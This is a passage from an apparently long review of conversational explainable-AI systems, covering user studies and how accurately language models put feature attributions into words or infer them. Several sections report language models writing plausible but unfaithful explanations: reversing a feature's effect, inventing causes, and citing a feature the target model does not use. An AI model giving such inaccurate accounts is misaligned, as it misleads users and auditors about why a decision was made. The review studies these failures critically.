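| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Participants took a median of 76.3 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. The machine-learning group gained the most accuracy from TalkToModel but were the least keen to use it again. One explained that they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

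Both interfaces' output contained all of the answers, so the scores measure how well people could find and read them. Two questions about the top features for a single patient accounted for almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard, where the user had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. A participant could have got full marks by reading off an unfaithful ranking, and no question required them to judge whether a prediction was right. Health workers' trust in TalkToModel rose as they worked through the questions. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to query could give people a false sense of trust in them.

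The conversational part of the system failed on only 6 of more than 1,000 messages in the study. That is much better than one would expect from the translation tests, perhaps because the questions were simpler and participants could rephrase them. The count may also leave out messages that TalkToModel misread but still answered.

### Letting a language model choose the tools

Newer systems don't use the special grammar. Developers give a general-purpose language model a list of functions and describe what each one does and what information it needs. The model picks a function and fills in the values, ordinary code runs the function on the target, and in most designs the model then writes up the result. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) keeps the calculation separate from the language model to reduce the risk of fabricated explanations.

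In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) applied this design to a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. In one test case, a user who has been looking at record 38 types "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The system should call `predict_one(id=38)` for the prediction and `cfes_one(id=38)` to search for counterfactuals. The best of four language models chose exactly the right calls for 93% to 94% of the questions, and the two weakest did so for 74% to 79%. Krjutškov and colleagues compare their best result with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems were tested on different questions, and language models wrote most of those used for Explainability Assistant.

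*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by replacing only the conversational part of TalkToModel with a tool-calling model and keeping its explanation methods. Lay users answered more questions correctly with the replacement. In one conversation, it correctly identified what the word "it" referred to, which the original system had lost track of.

ECHO, built at Hasselt University in Belgium (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025), gives the language model more freedom. The system's tools search the target's source code, query its training data and retrieve general knowledge from the language model itself. ECHO also turns the target's own functions into tools. For example, a decision tree that predicts heart disease supplies one tool that makes predictions and another that returns the tree's structure.

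When a user types a question, three copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each generate a plan, which is a sequence of tools with reasons for choosing them. Another call to the model merges the three plans into one. The user can add, remove or reorder steps before running the plan. Each tool can use the results of earlier ones, and the language model then derives an answer from all the results. For example, the merged plan for explaining why a patient called Bob is at risk of heart disease has three steps: fetch the tree's structure, reason about it and extract the answer.

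ECHO covers 18 types of explanation and can answer questions that TalkToModel has no operation for, such as how many layers a neural network has. But ECHO's language model writes the final answer without the templates that constrain TalkToModel's answers. Vanbrabant and colleagues demonstrated ECHO on three models but did not run a user study.

### When the target runs the conversation

In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, a single language model does the original task, interprets the user's questions about its answers, and produces explanations. If a user asks why it gave its answer to item 26 in a set of common-sense questions, the model translates the request into `filter id 26 and rationalize`. It then writes a reason, which a template turns into the reply.

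The explanations in LLMCheckup all appear in the same chat window, but they rest on very different evidence. Some are feature attributions, which software calculates from the model's internals. The `rationalize` operation asks the model to explain its own answer. For a counterfactual, the model writes an altered input that is supposed to change its answer, but someone has to run the model on that input to check whether it does.

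Wang and colleagues tested how well five models translated 119 questions into operations. The largest model got 67% right with TalkToModel's method of enforcing a grammar, and 88% right when it first chose an operation from the full list and then filled in the details. If the model's output doesn't match any operation, the software substitutes the most similar one. That keeps the conversation going, but when the system can't answer a question, it may answer a different one instead.

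Using a single model makes the system simpler to build, but a weak model then has to interpret questions about its own mistakes. Even with the better method, the smallest model got only 64% of the translations right. Wang and colleagues describe self-explanation as crucial for faithfulness, but they did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and they left user studies for later work.

### Where errors enter

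A conversational system can misread the user's question. If a loan applicant types "Would you have approved half as much?", the system might halve their income instead of the loan. The engine would then return a correct answer to a question the applicant didn't ask. Restating the question helps an attentive user notice the mistake. TalkToModel's templates name the group and the change they describe, and Krjutškov and colleagues' assistant has to describe what it is about to do.

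A system can understand the question and still choose a method that can't answer it. For example, a feature attribution won't tell the applicant what to change. ECHO's three planners each produced a plan for the question about Bob, with plausible reasons, but only one plan would have led to a correct answer.

ECHO also has a weak method for answering questions about how to get a different result. It looks for the most similar person in the data who got that result. If the most similar successful applicant has two years of repayments and a higher salary, the refused applicant could easily conclude that they need both, even if one would be enough. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to search for the smallest change that would change the result.

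The language model can report a tool's output accurately when the output itself is misleading. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that fluent wording makes this worse by turning noisy evidence into a confident explanation. They propose splitting a draft explanation into separate claims and testing the doubtful ones by running the model being explained on altered inputs. For example, a draft might say that a game-playing agent decided to make a stone pickaxe because it needed iron. The system can then take everything related to iron out of the game. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim has failed, and the system removes or rewrites it.

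The study measured counterfactual simulatability, with a language model as the observer, on 41 questions about three agents trained to play Crafter, a survival game. When the system tested its claims, the observer got 46% of its predictions right, compared with 20% for a plain dashboard, the best alternative, and 18% for a version that only reflected on its own draft. Explanations written by language models averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, whether or not they were faithful. The system used about 2.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) with testing as without it.

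Even when a language model is given a faithful result, its reply may go beyond that result. Nguyen and colleagues found such departures in 6% to 9% of their system's test replies. ECHO also did this when Vanbrabant and colleagues tested it on Bob's case, which they had set up so that a slight *increase* in his blood pressure would change the prediction to "not at risk". When they asked how Bob could improve his result, ECHO had the tree's structure available but recommended lower cholesterol, better blood pressure and more exercise. The tree does not use cholesterol. ECHO had also cited Bob's cholesterol when explaining why he was at risk. Vanbrabant and colleagues present that answer as a success, but it must have been wrong too if the tree ignores cholesterol.

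ECHO sometimes gave a wrong answer even when its plan was correct. Vanbrabant and colleagues suggest keeping a person involved, so that the language model "can try again until the answer is satisfactory". Nguyen and colleagues object that almost any plausible answer is likely to satisfy the user, whether or not it matches what the target did. Someone asking about Bob could well have accepted the advice to lower his cholesterol, since a doctor might have said the same.

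## How accurately can a language model describe another model's reasons?

When ECHO advised Bob to lower his cholesterol, it gave a reason that was not in the decision tree, even though it had access to the tree. How often a language model does this depends on whether its task is translation or inference. In *translation*, software has already computed the attributions, and the language model only puts them into words. In *inference*, the language model sees the target model's inputs and outputs but not its internal activity, and has to work out what drove the result. Language models can translate well, though small ones make many mistakes. They are poor at inference unless they get a good deal of evidence about the target.

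### The same loans, with and without the attributions

Geng and colleagues tested both jobs on the same data, 39,239 loans made through the online lender LendingClub between 2007 and 2011. They trained two target models, XGBoost and a logistic regression, to predict which borrowers would default. The logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see what each feature contributed. For XGBoost, they computed SHAP values instead. Both methods gave a ranking of the 24 features for every loan, which they used as the answer key.

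They then ran three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 500 loans that the targets had not trained on. The targets had classified half of these loans wrongly.

The translation task was a test of copying. Each language model received the ranking, with instructions to copy the feature names in the order shown and not to explain anything. The outputs contained no prose and no indication of whether a feature had helped or hurt the borrower. There was one mistake in the 3,000 outputs, where Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years".

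For inference, the researchers withheld the ranking. The language model saw one borrower's 24 values and the target's predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most. The score was

Overlap@4 = (features in both the model's top four and the true top four) / 4

Choosing four features at random would score 4/24, or 0.167, on average. In some runs, the prompt also included two other borrowers with their correct top features.

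| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression. Claude missed all four features for 381 of the 500 borrowers. It must have kept choosing the same sorts of wrong features to do that badly. Geng and colleagues think the language models fell back on general ideas about credit risk. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it began by telling the model it was an expert credit risk analyst.

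The two examples helped more with the logistic regression, which uses the same weights for everyone, than with XGBoost, where a feature's effect can depend on the others. Some of the improvement may come from repeating features named in the examples. The two logistic regression examples name seven features between them, and a language model could raise its score just by choosing from those. Even with examples, GPT-4-turbo found all four of XGBoost's top features for only 3 of 500 borrowers.

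Geng and colleagues also requested a ranking of all 24 features and measured its order with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, and a random one has a τ of about 0. For the features that appeared near the top of both rankings, τ never rose above 0.4. Gemini never produced a complete ranking and often stopped after one or two features.

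All three language models are old by now, and newer ones might guess better, but much of the problem is missing evidence. Suppose a language model sees only the refused applicant's details and the score of 0.30. The target model could have produced that score by penalising missing credit histories, or by ignoring credit history and penalising large loans. No language model, however capable, could tell which from that one input and output.

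### An earlier and more hopeful result

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, found that GPT-4 could infer which features mattered to a target model's output about as well as some standard methods. For each case, they generated 10,000 slightly altered copies, ran the target on them, and showed GPT-4 the 16 on which the target was most confident. The prompt listed how much each feature had changed and whether the output had changed. The features had letters for names, so GPT-4 couldn't rely on what usually matters in lending.

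GPT-4 explained a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on four datasets with 4 to 13 features. The researchers scored explanations of the neural network by making small changes to the features they named and measuring how much the output changed. TalkToModel uses a similar method to choose between LIME and SHAP. On average, GPT-4 did about as well as LIME with 1,000 samples and better than LIME with 16.

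GPT-4 also beat SHAP, even on the logistic regression, but the comparison was hardly fair because explanations were scored against the regression's weights. SHAP instead measures how far each feature moves the prediction for a particular person away from the average prediction, so a feature with a large weight gets a SHAP value near zero if the person's value for it is average.

The results also varied a lot between datasets. When GPT-4 explained the logistic regression using the simpler of two prompts, it found the most important feature every time in the credit data but only about 1% of the time in data on reoffending. Several features in the reoffending data mattered almost equally, and GPT-4 tended to list them alphabetically. Giving it more than 16 samples made its answers worse, which Kroeger and colleagues attributed to trouble with long prompts. Newer models handle long prompts far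 better, so that limit may no longer apply.

Explainers now have less need to infer a model's reasons, because a language model that can query the target can usually call SHAP or LIME as a tool. People without that access still depend on inference. An applicant who pastes a refusal letter into a chatbot has only one case and no way to run the target again, much like the language models in the credit study.

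### Putting the attributions into prose

Explingo, a system from MIT, uses a language model only for translation. Its developers wanted to limit opportunities for error, according to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two parts, both of which use GPT-4o.

The narrator receives the largest SHAP contributions, the feature values and a short description of what the target model predicts. It might turn "living area, 2,090 square feet, +16,382" into a statement that the living space raises the predicted house price by about $16,400. The user can also give it a few sample explanations to imitate.

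The grader compares the explanation with the SHAP values. It marks accuracy as 0 or 1 and completeness from 0 to 2, and rates from 0 to 4 how well the style matches the user's samples. Ordinary code scores conciseness by counting words. A developer can set a minimum score, so that users see the original chart whenever the explanation scores lower. On a validation set of 50 explanations, the grader's accuracy marks matched human marks 96% of the time.

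With no samples to imitate, the narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy (after rescaling) but only 2.5 for style. One handwritten sample raised style to 3.6 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Adding three more samples that had already passed the grader raised accuracy to 3.8.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes by the grader, GPT-4o. In one set of explanations about malware in PDF files, it marked every narrative tested with the best settings as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues suspect the cause was phrases such as "the larger file size", because the grader had no information about typical sizes. GPT-4o also rejected a correct statement that, according to the attributions, a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. The researchers speculate that it was being cautious about poisonous mushrooms.

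Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested translation on harder cases. They used four datasets on credit, employment and education, and took 100 people from each for whom the target's prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Five language models received each person's details and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person. Another language model extracted the claims, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP values. This table shows how often the explanations gave the right direction for a feature, that is, whether it counted for or against the person:

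| | All four datasets | German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% |

Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call *plausible falsehoods*, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In 86% of the errors about direction, the explanation presented a factor that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history both counted in applicants' favour, but GPT-4o mini never described either correctly.

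That kind of error matters even if it is rare. If a critical credit history improves an applicant's chances, the lender should want to know, because the data or the model may be faulty. A language model that reverses the effect in its explanation to match common sense hides this from the lender.

Language models also invented reasons when the attributions contained none. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%. For a third of the students in the sample, the top three features had all lowered the risk, but not enough to bring it down to the threshold. A truthful explanation would have been that the threshold was very low. Two of the language models instead described strengths as weaknesses, and told students who had never failed a class that their record showed "challenges in the past".

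Checking and rewriting can remove many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, deliberately chosen as the worst of four batches. About 30 of them got the rank, direction or value of at least one feature wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each narrative and a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, a check taken from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). Claude then rewrote the narratives that had errors. After two rounds, only three narratives still failed.

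When He and Martens added another step to make the prose flow better, at least 25 narratives still failed after the same number of rounds. The recommendations from this step sometimes included grouping similar features, which changed their order of importance, or reversing a feature's direction so that it made more sense.

### What a good score rewards

The checks in these experiments compare individual claims with the attributions. Lukassen and colleagues had language models rate whole explanations instead, and the attributions hardly affected the ratings.

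Researchers generated 660 explanations of forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model (four types), the feature-attribution method (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model that wrote the explanation (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or the much smaller Llama-3-8B) and the prompting strategy (eight types). Two language models rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

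The choice of language model mattered most, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, depending on the criterion. Providing SHAP or LIME attributions made a clear difference only to relevance for experts, where it accounted for 2% of the variation. Explanations averaged 4.28 with either method and 4.24 with neither. Elaborate prompting didn't help much either. The best strategy, which merged several drafts, scored 0.09 points more than a plain request but used seven times as many tokens.

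Explanations written without attributions averaged 4.49 for accuracy, compared with 4.53 for those based on SHAP, but this doesn't show that attributions are unnecessary. The score measured whether an explanation matched the information in the prompt, so an explanation without attributions could do well by reporting the forecast correctly and adding sensible remarks about cold weather and holidays. Nobody checked whether the reasons in these explanations were the forecasting model's. DeepSeek-R1, which came first among the writers, was also one of the two judges, and language models tend to rate their own work more highly.

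People's ratings have similar problems. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) took 20 exchanges from earlier conversations about loan and diabetes predictions. For each one, they had a GPT model write an alternative to the original template-based reply, using the same underlying explanation. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the replies, but not everyone rated all of them.

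Both experts and laypeople found the GPT replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. On a scale of 1 to 5, experts rated the GPT replies 4.19 for usefulness and the templates 2.94, while laypeople rated them 3.94 and 2.49. However, experts rated the templates higher for factual correctness (4.54 to 3.82), and laypeople rated the two about equally.

The gap was largest for replies based on SHAP, where experts gave the templates 4.55 for correctness and the GPT replies 2.35. Feustel and colleagues trace this to how they presented the attributions. To make the charts easier to read, the original system had flipped the axis so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but GPT sometimes reverted to the usual meaning of the bars. The score of 2.35 is uncertain because it comes from only five replies and experts agreed very little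 on factual correctness overall. The same mistake could affect any system that labels its numbers in an unusual way.

### When a correct translation misleads

All the accuracy checks on translation compare the prose with the attributions, not with the target model itself. A language model can therefore pass every check and still give the user a false idea of why they got the result.

An accurate sentence about the refused applicant's attributions would be:

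> Compared with the average application, your missing credit history lowered the score by 0.30 and the size of the loan lowered it by 0.05, while your income raised it by 0.05.

A language model that was trying to be more helpful might write:

> You have never borrowed, so we couldn't tell whether you would keep up the repayments, and £10,000 is a lot for a first loan. Your healthy salary did count in your favour.

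The second sentence names the same features in the same order and gets their directions right, so it would pass the checks for rank and direction. But it also gives a cause, and the attribution doesn't show why the target penalises missing histories. Perhaps many past applicants without a history came through the same broker, whose customers often defaulted for other reasons. The phrase "a lot for a first loan" also suggests that the loan size mattered more because the applicant had never borrowed, but the size took off 0.05 regardless of borrowing history.

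*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes a stricter audit. The baseline, the cited contributions and any remainder must add up to the stated score, and every number in the prose must come from the attribution. The second sentence would fail because it leaves out the contributions. If the language model included them, the numbers would pass, but the invented motive would remain.

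Van den Bulck and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini told some students that their poor health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school", even though the prompt had stated that the target model did not use health.

The accurate sentence also has weaknesses, because it depends on the attribution. The +0.05 for income is correct but misleading for this applicant. The credit study's answer key may have had a similar problem. Two of its 24 features were the top and bottom of the borrower's credit score range, which are four points apart in every example that Geng and colleagues print. A target model can give weight to either one or split it between them, so their places in the ranking may be partly arbitrary.

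Attributions also depend on the comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a feature can be relevant with one baseline and irrelevant with another. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with other people who have no credit history, whose average score is 0.35. The attribution is now

0.35 (baseline) + 0 (income) + 0 (missing credit history) − 0.05 (loan size) = 0.30

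The missing history contributes nothing because everyone in the comparison group lacks one, so the size of the loan becomes the main reason for the low score. Both attributions describe the same model correctly. But if a language model summarized the second as "the size of your loan lowered your score", the applicant might draw the same wrong conclusion as from the chatbot's false explanation.

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six of them on four datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlations between the six methods' rankings were below 0.5, even though people widely treat the methods as interchangeable. Of the practitioners interviewed for the 2022 study, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled way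 in which the practitioners resolved them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before treating a difference between them as a fault. A user who reads only the language model's prose can't check this unless the prose names the method and the comparison. The phrase "compared with the average application" states the comparison, but a language model might cut a phrase like this to make the explanation read more smoothly.

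## Do users understand and decide better after talking to an explainer?

A language model can describe an attribution accurately in prose without helping the reader understand it, so researchers also test explanations on people. Users clearly like explanations in ordinary language, and talking to an explainer often helps them understand more. There is much less evidence that it helps them make better decisions. In one experiment with 306 people, those who talked to a language model were the most likely to abandon correct judgements.

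### Users like prose

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, recruited 166 online shoppers to compare two ways of explaining why an AI system had judged a product review genuine or fake. One highlighted the words that had most influenced the judgement, and the other gave a short list of reasons from ChatGPT in everyday language. For one fake review, one listed reason was that the reviewer had supposedly bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

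Participants saw the two explanations side by side for six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (prose much better). Satisfaction averaged 1.33. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the ratings gives an effect size (d) of 1.27, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Participants also rated the prose better on understandability (1.31), trust (1.22), help with the decision (1.20), persuasiveness (1.04) and mental effort (0.83).

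Most of these scores seem to reflect a single overall opinion. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and ratings of trust and decision help at about 0.96. So the score for decision help doesn't show that anyone decided better. Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether participants became better at recognising fake reviews. ChatGPT had judged all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't show how people would react to a persuasive defence of a wrong answer.

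The two explanations described different systems. The highlighting came from an existing classifier, whereas ChatGPT judged each review itself and explained that judgement. Its instructions drew on interviews in which ten people described what made them suspicious of a review, such as excessive detail or repeated recommendations. The researchers say they did not intend these instructions to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and they used a second prompt to ask for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The reasons therefore matched shoppers' own ideas about fake reviews, so it isn't surprising that shoppers found them clear, but nobody tested whether the reasons were faithful.

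Truss and Feuerriegel (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* by having 128 people rate charts from five explanation methods, with and without a language model's description. The description raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales.

Users may also prefer an explanation that is known to be less faithful. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested explanations of film recommendations on 326 students and staff at a Belgian university. Their recommender treats each user as a mixture of five types of viewer, and averages the ratings that those types would give a film:

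predicted rating = Σ (user's share of type t) × (rating that type t gives the film)

If someone is 70% a type that gives a film 4.5 and 30% a type that gives it 3.5, the predicted rating is 4.2.

One group of participants got only recommendations. The other three also got a short explanation from a language model, based on the viewer types, on films the person had rated highly, or on both. An explanation based on past ratings might be that someone would love *The Martian* because, like *Interstellar*, it mixes space adventure with hope. The recommender doesn't compare films this way, although past ratings affect its recommendations indirectly by determining the user's mixture of types.

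Participants rated all three kinds of explanation highly, with a median of 4 out of 5 on every question. But they rated explanations based on past ratings as slightly more transparent than those based on viewer types, even when asked whether they now understood, in broad terms, how the system worked. This may be partly because the language model was instructed not to mention the weights given to each viewer type. A typical explanation based on viewer types praised *Iron Man* for combining action with thoughtful storytelling, and participants complained that such remarks could apply to any film.

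Explanations that combined both sources were the least satisfying, and some participants couldn't see what the films had in common. None of the explanations made people rate the recommended films higher than the group without explanations did.

### Learning to read an explanation

To measure understanding, researchers need a task that requires it. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) used three image classifiers with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* They picked five images on which all three classifiers gave the same answer, and showed 120 participants which parts of each image had influenced each classifier. Participants had to use this information to choose the most accurate classifier. For a photo of a Siamese cat, the best classifier had relied on the cat's head and body, while a weaker one had also relied on the background.

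Some participants saw explanations from LIME, and others saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most affected the output. After a first attempt at the task, half of the participants spent 15 minutes studying an explanation alone. The rest discussed it by text with what they thought was an AI system but was really a human expert. Then everyone tried the task again. The table shows how often they chose the best classifier:

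| | Reading alone, before | Reading alone, after | Conversation, before | Conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 37% | 40% | 38% | 53% |
| Grad-CAM | 81% | 79% | 82% | 92% |

The conversation also raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while reading alone raised them by 0.3 points at most. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance. Before the conversation, people with LIME explanations did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. People with Grad-CAM explanations did more than twice as well, yet rated their understanding about the same.

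The researchers deliberately chose images on which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. That makes the task a reasonable test of whether people can read an explanation, but participants could also do well by choosing whichever explanation looked most sensible. Outside the experiment, an accurate model won't always have the most sensible-looking explanation.

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the human experts with EMCEE, a system that uses a language model to answer questions about explanations. Few real conversations were available for training, so the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images and text, on conversations it generated itself. In each of five rounds, LLaVA generated 2,000 practice conversations, a second model removed answers that seemed false, such as a claim that Grad-CAM has no limitations,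 and the researchers trained LLaVA on the rest.

They then gave 60 people the same kind of classifier task, this time with four explanation methods. A third of them talked to EMCEE, a third to the original LLaVA, and a third read alone. Averaged over the four methods, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with LLaVA and 2 with reading. The task had five images, so EMCEE's improvement amounts to about one more correct choice per person. The figures for each method are very rough because only five people tried each combination of method and group.

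Self-rated understanding rose by 1.3 points with EMCEE and 0.8 with LLaVA. LLaVA produced about 60% of EMCEE's gain in self-rated understanding, but less than 40% of its improvement on the task. Both systems also gave wrong answers. In a sample, three annotators judged 80% to 87% of EMCEE's answers to be factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% of LLaVA's.

### Predicting the model

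Someone who can pick the best of three classifiers may still not know how any of them will classify the next case. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people by intuition. They then studied ten other cases with the model's predictions and explanations, and answered a practice question after each. Finally, they guessed what the model would predict for the original ten people. One group got all the explanations for a case in a single report. The other group got the same types of explanation in a chat window by clicking on questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. Participants could not type their own questions, and the system did not use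 a language model.

The chat group did better in the final test, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). The published statistics imply that a random member of the chat group would beat a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. However, the chat group did no better on the practice questions. Its members also felt no more confident and did not think they understood the model any better, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

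Mindlin and colleagues' result may depend on which participants they excluded. They recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who failed attention checks or finished suspiciously fast, which is common in online studies. They also excluded anyone who justified their final answers by citing "work-life balance", a random attribute the researchers had added to the data, which had no effect on the predictions. Some of those people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the explanations, and excluding them could distort the comparison if one format caused more misunderstandings than the other.

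Within the chat group, people who asked more questions about individual attributes tended to predict the model better (a correlation of 0.51). The best performers were especially likely to ask what would happen if an attribute changed, though both the best and worst performers rated these what-if explanations the least useful. The correlation doesn't prove that asking about attributes helped, since more motivated people may ask more and learn more.

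### Loan decisions when the AI is sometimes wrong

A loan officer needs to notice when a model is wrong, not just predict its output. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 306 people, who each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They saw 11 features of each applicant, including income, loan amount and whether there was a credit history. They made a first decision alone, saw an AI system's prediction, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

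Everyone saw the AI's prediction, but the explanations differed between five groups of about 61 people:

- **No explanation.** Participants saw only the prediction.
- **Dashboard.** Tabs gave access to five types of explanation: SHAP, a counterfactual, a what-if tool, a decision tree and a chart of each feature's general effect.
- **Button chat.** A simple scripted chatbot offered the same five types through buttons and menus.
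- **Button chat with reminders.** This version also referred to the features that participants had said mattered most to their own first decision, to encourage them to compare their reasoning with the AI's.
- **Language model agent.** Participants could type any question. GPT-4 chose among the same explanation methods and put the results into words.

In the chat groups, participants had to view at least two types of explanation in each conversation before they could move on. The results were as follows:

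| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat with reminders | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

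Without explanations, people kept a correct decision a little more than half the time when the AI disagreed (an RSR of 0.57). RSR fell to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language model agent. It was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without, and significantly lower with the agent than with the dashboard.

People in every group with explanations were somewhat more likely to drop a wrong decision when the AI was right (measured by RAIR), but only the plain button chat was significantly better than no explanation. The agent made people much more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, but did not clearly make them more likely to accept its correct answers.

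Accuracy barely changed because these two effects roughly cancelled out. Suppose someone disagrees with the AI about four applicants, and the AI is right about three of them. At the average rates for people without explanations, they would make (3 × 0.35) + 0.57 = 1.62 correct decisions, compared with (3 × 0.48) + 0.11 = 1.55 at the agent group's rates. With the plain button chat, they would make 2.03, which fits that group's slightly higher accuracy. However, the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. Every group scored below the 70% that participants would have achieved by always copying the AI.

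The paper's abstract and results section differ on whether conversation improved understanding. According to the abstract, a conversational interface "can bring about a better understanding of the AI system among users" than a dashboard. In the results section, He and colleagues write that they found no support for this hypothesis. Ratings of understanding were slightly higher for the plain button chat than for the dashboard, but the differences between the dashboard and the two button chats were not significant.

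They also measured understanding more objectively. After each decision, participants named the three features that had influenced it most, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP ranking for that applicant. The top feature in the ranking was worth 11 points and the bottom one was worth 1. In the standard version of the measure, later choices count for less:

score = (r₁ + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/2) / (11 + 10/log₂3 + 9/2)

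where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the participant's three choices, in order. Someone who named the features that SHAP ranked first, third and fifth would score 0.93. The language model agent's users did significantly worse on this measure than users of the dashboard or either button chat.

The measure is flawed because participants named the reasons for their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it could get a low score. That probably doesn't explain the agent group's result, since its members agreed with the AI as often as other participants did. They seem to have adopted the AI's conclusions without learning which features produced them.

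A questionnaire would not have revealed the problem, because the four groups with explanations rated them similarly for completeness, coherence, clarity and usefulness. The agent's users reported slightly less trust in the AI than the other groups with explanations, but the difference was not significant. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the AI.

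The agent's results warrant caution. The researchers added the agent group as a follow-up, so it was not part of the plan they had registered before collecting data. GPT-4 is also an old model. The AI made only three mistakes in ten applications, so each participant had at most three chances to keep a correct decision against its advice. This makes individual RSR scores crude, though the gap between the group averages is large.

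### A model with visible faults

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a better chance of catching mistakes by deliberately training a model on too little data. Its predictions of hourly bike rentals were off by about 130 on average instead of about 80. Some of its faults were easy to see, such as predicting more rentals when the wind was strong.

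The model being explained was interpretable, and all 42 participants could see plots of how each feature affected its predictions. The model did badly on half of the 16 practice cases, and participants saw the true number of rentals after making their own prediction. The researchers had also told them that the model was imperfect. During practice, one group could question an assistant based on an OpenAI language model, while the other had fixed written answers to common questions. Both groups then made new predictions without help, for a cash bonus.

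| | Language model assistant | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% (guessing) |

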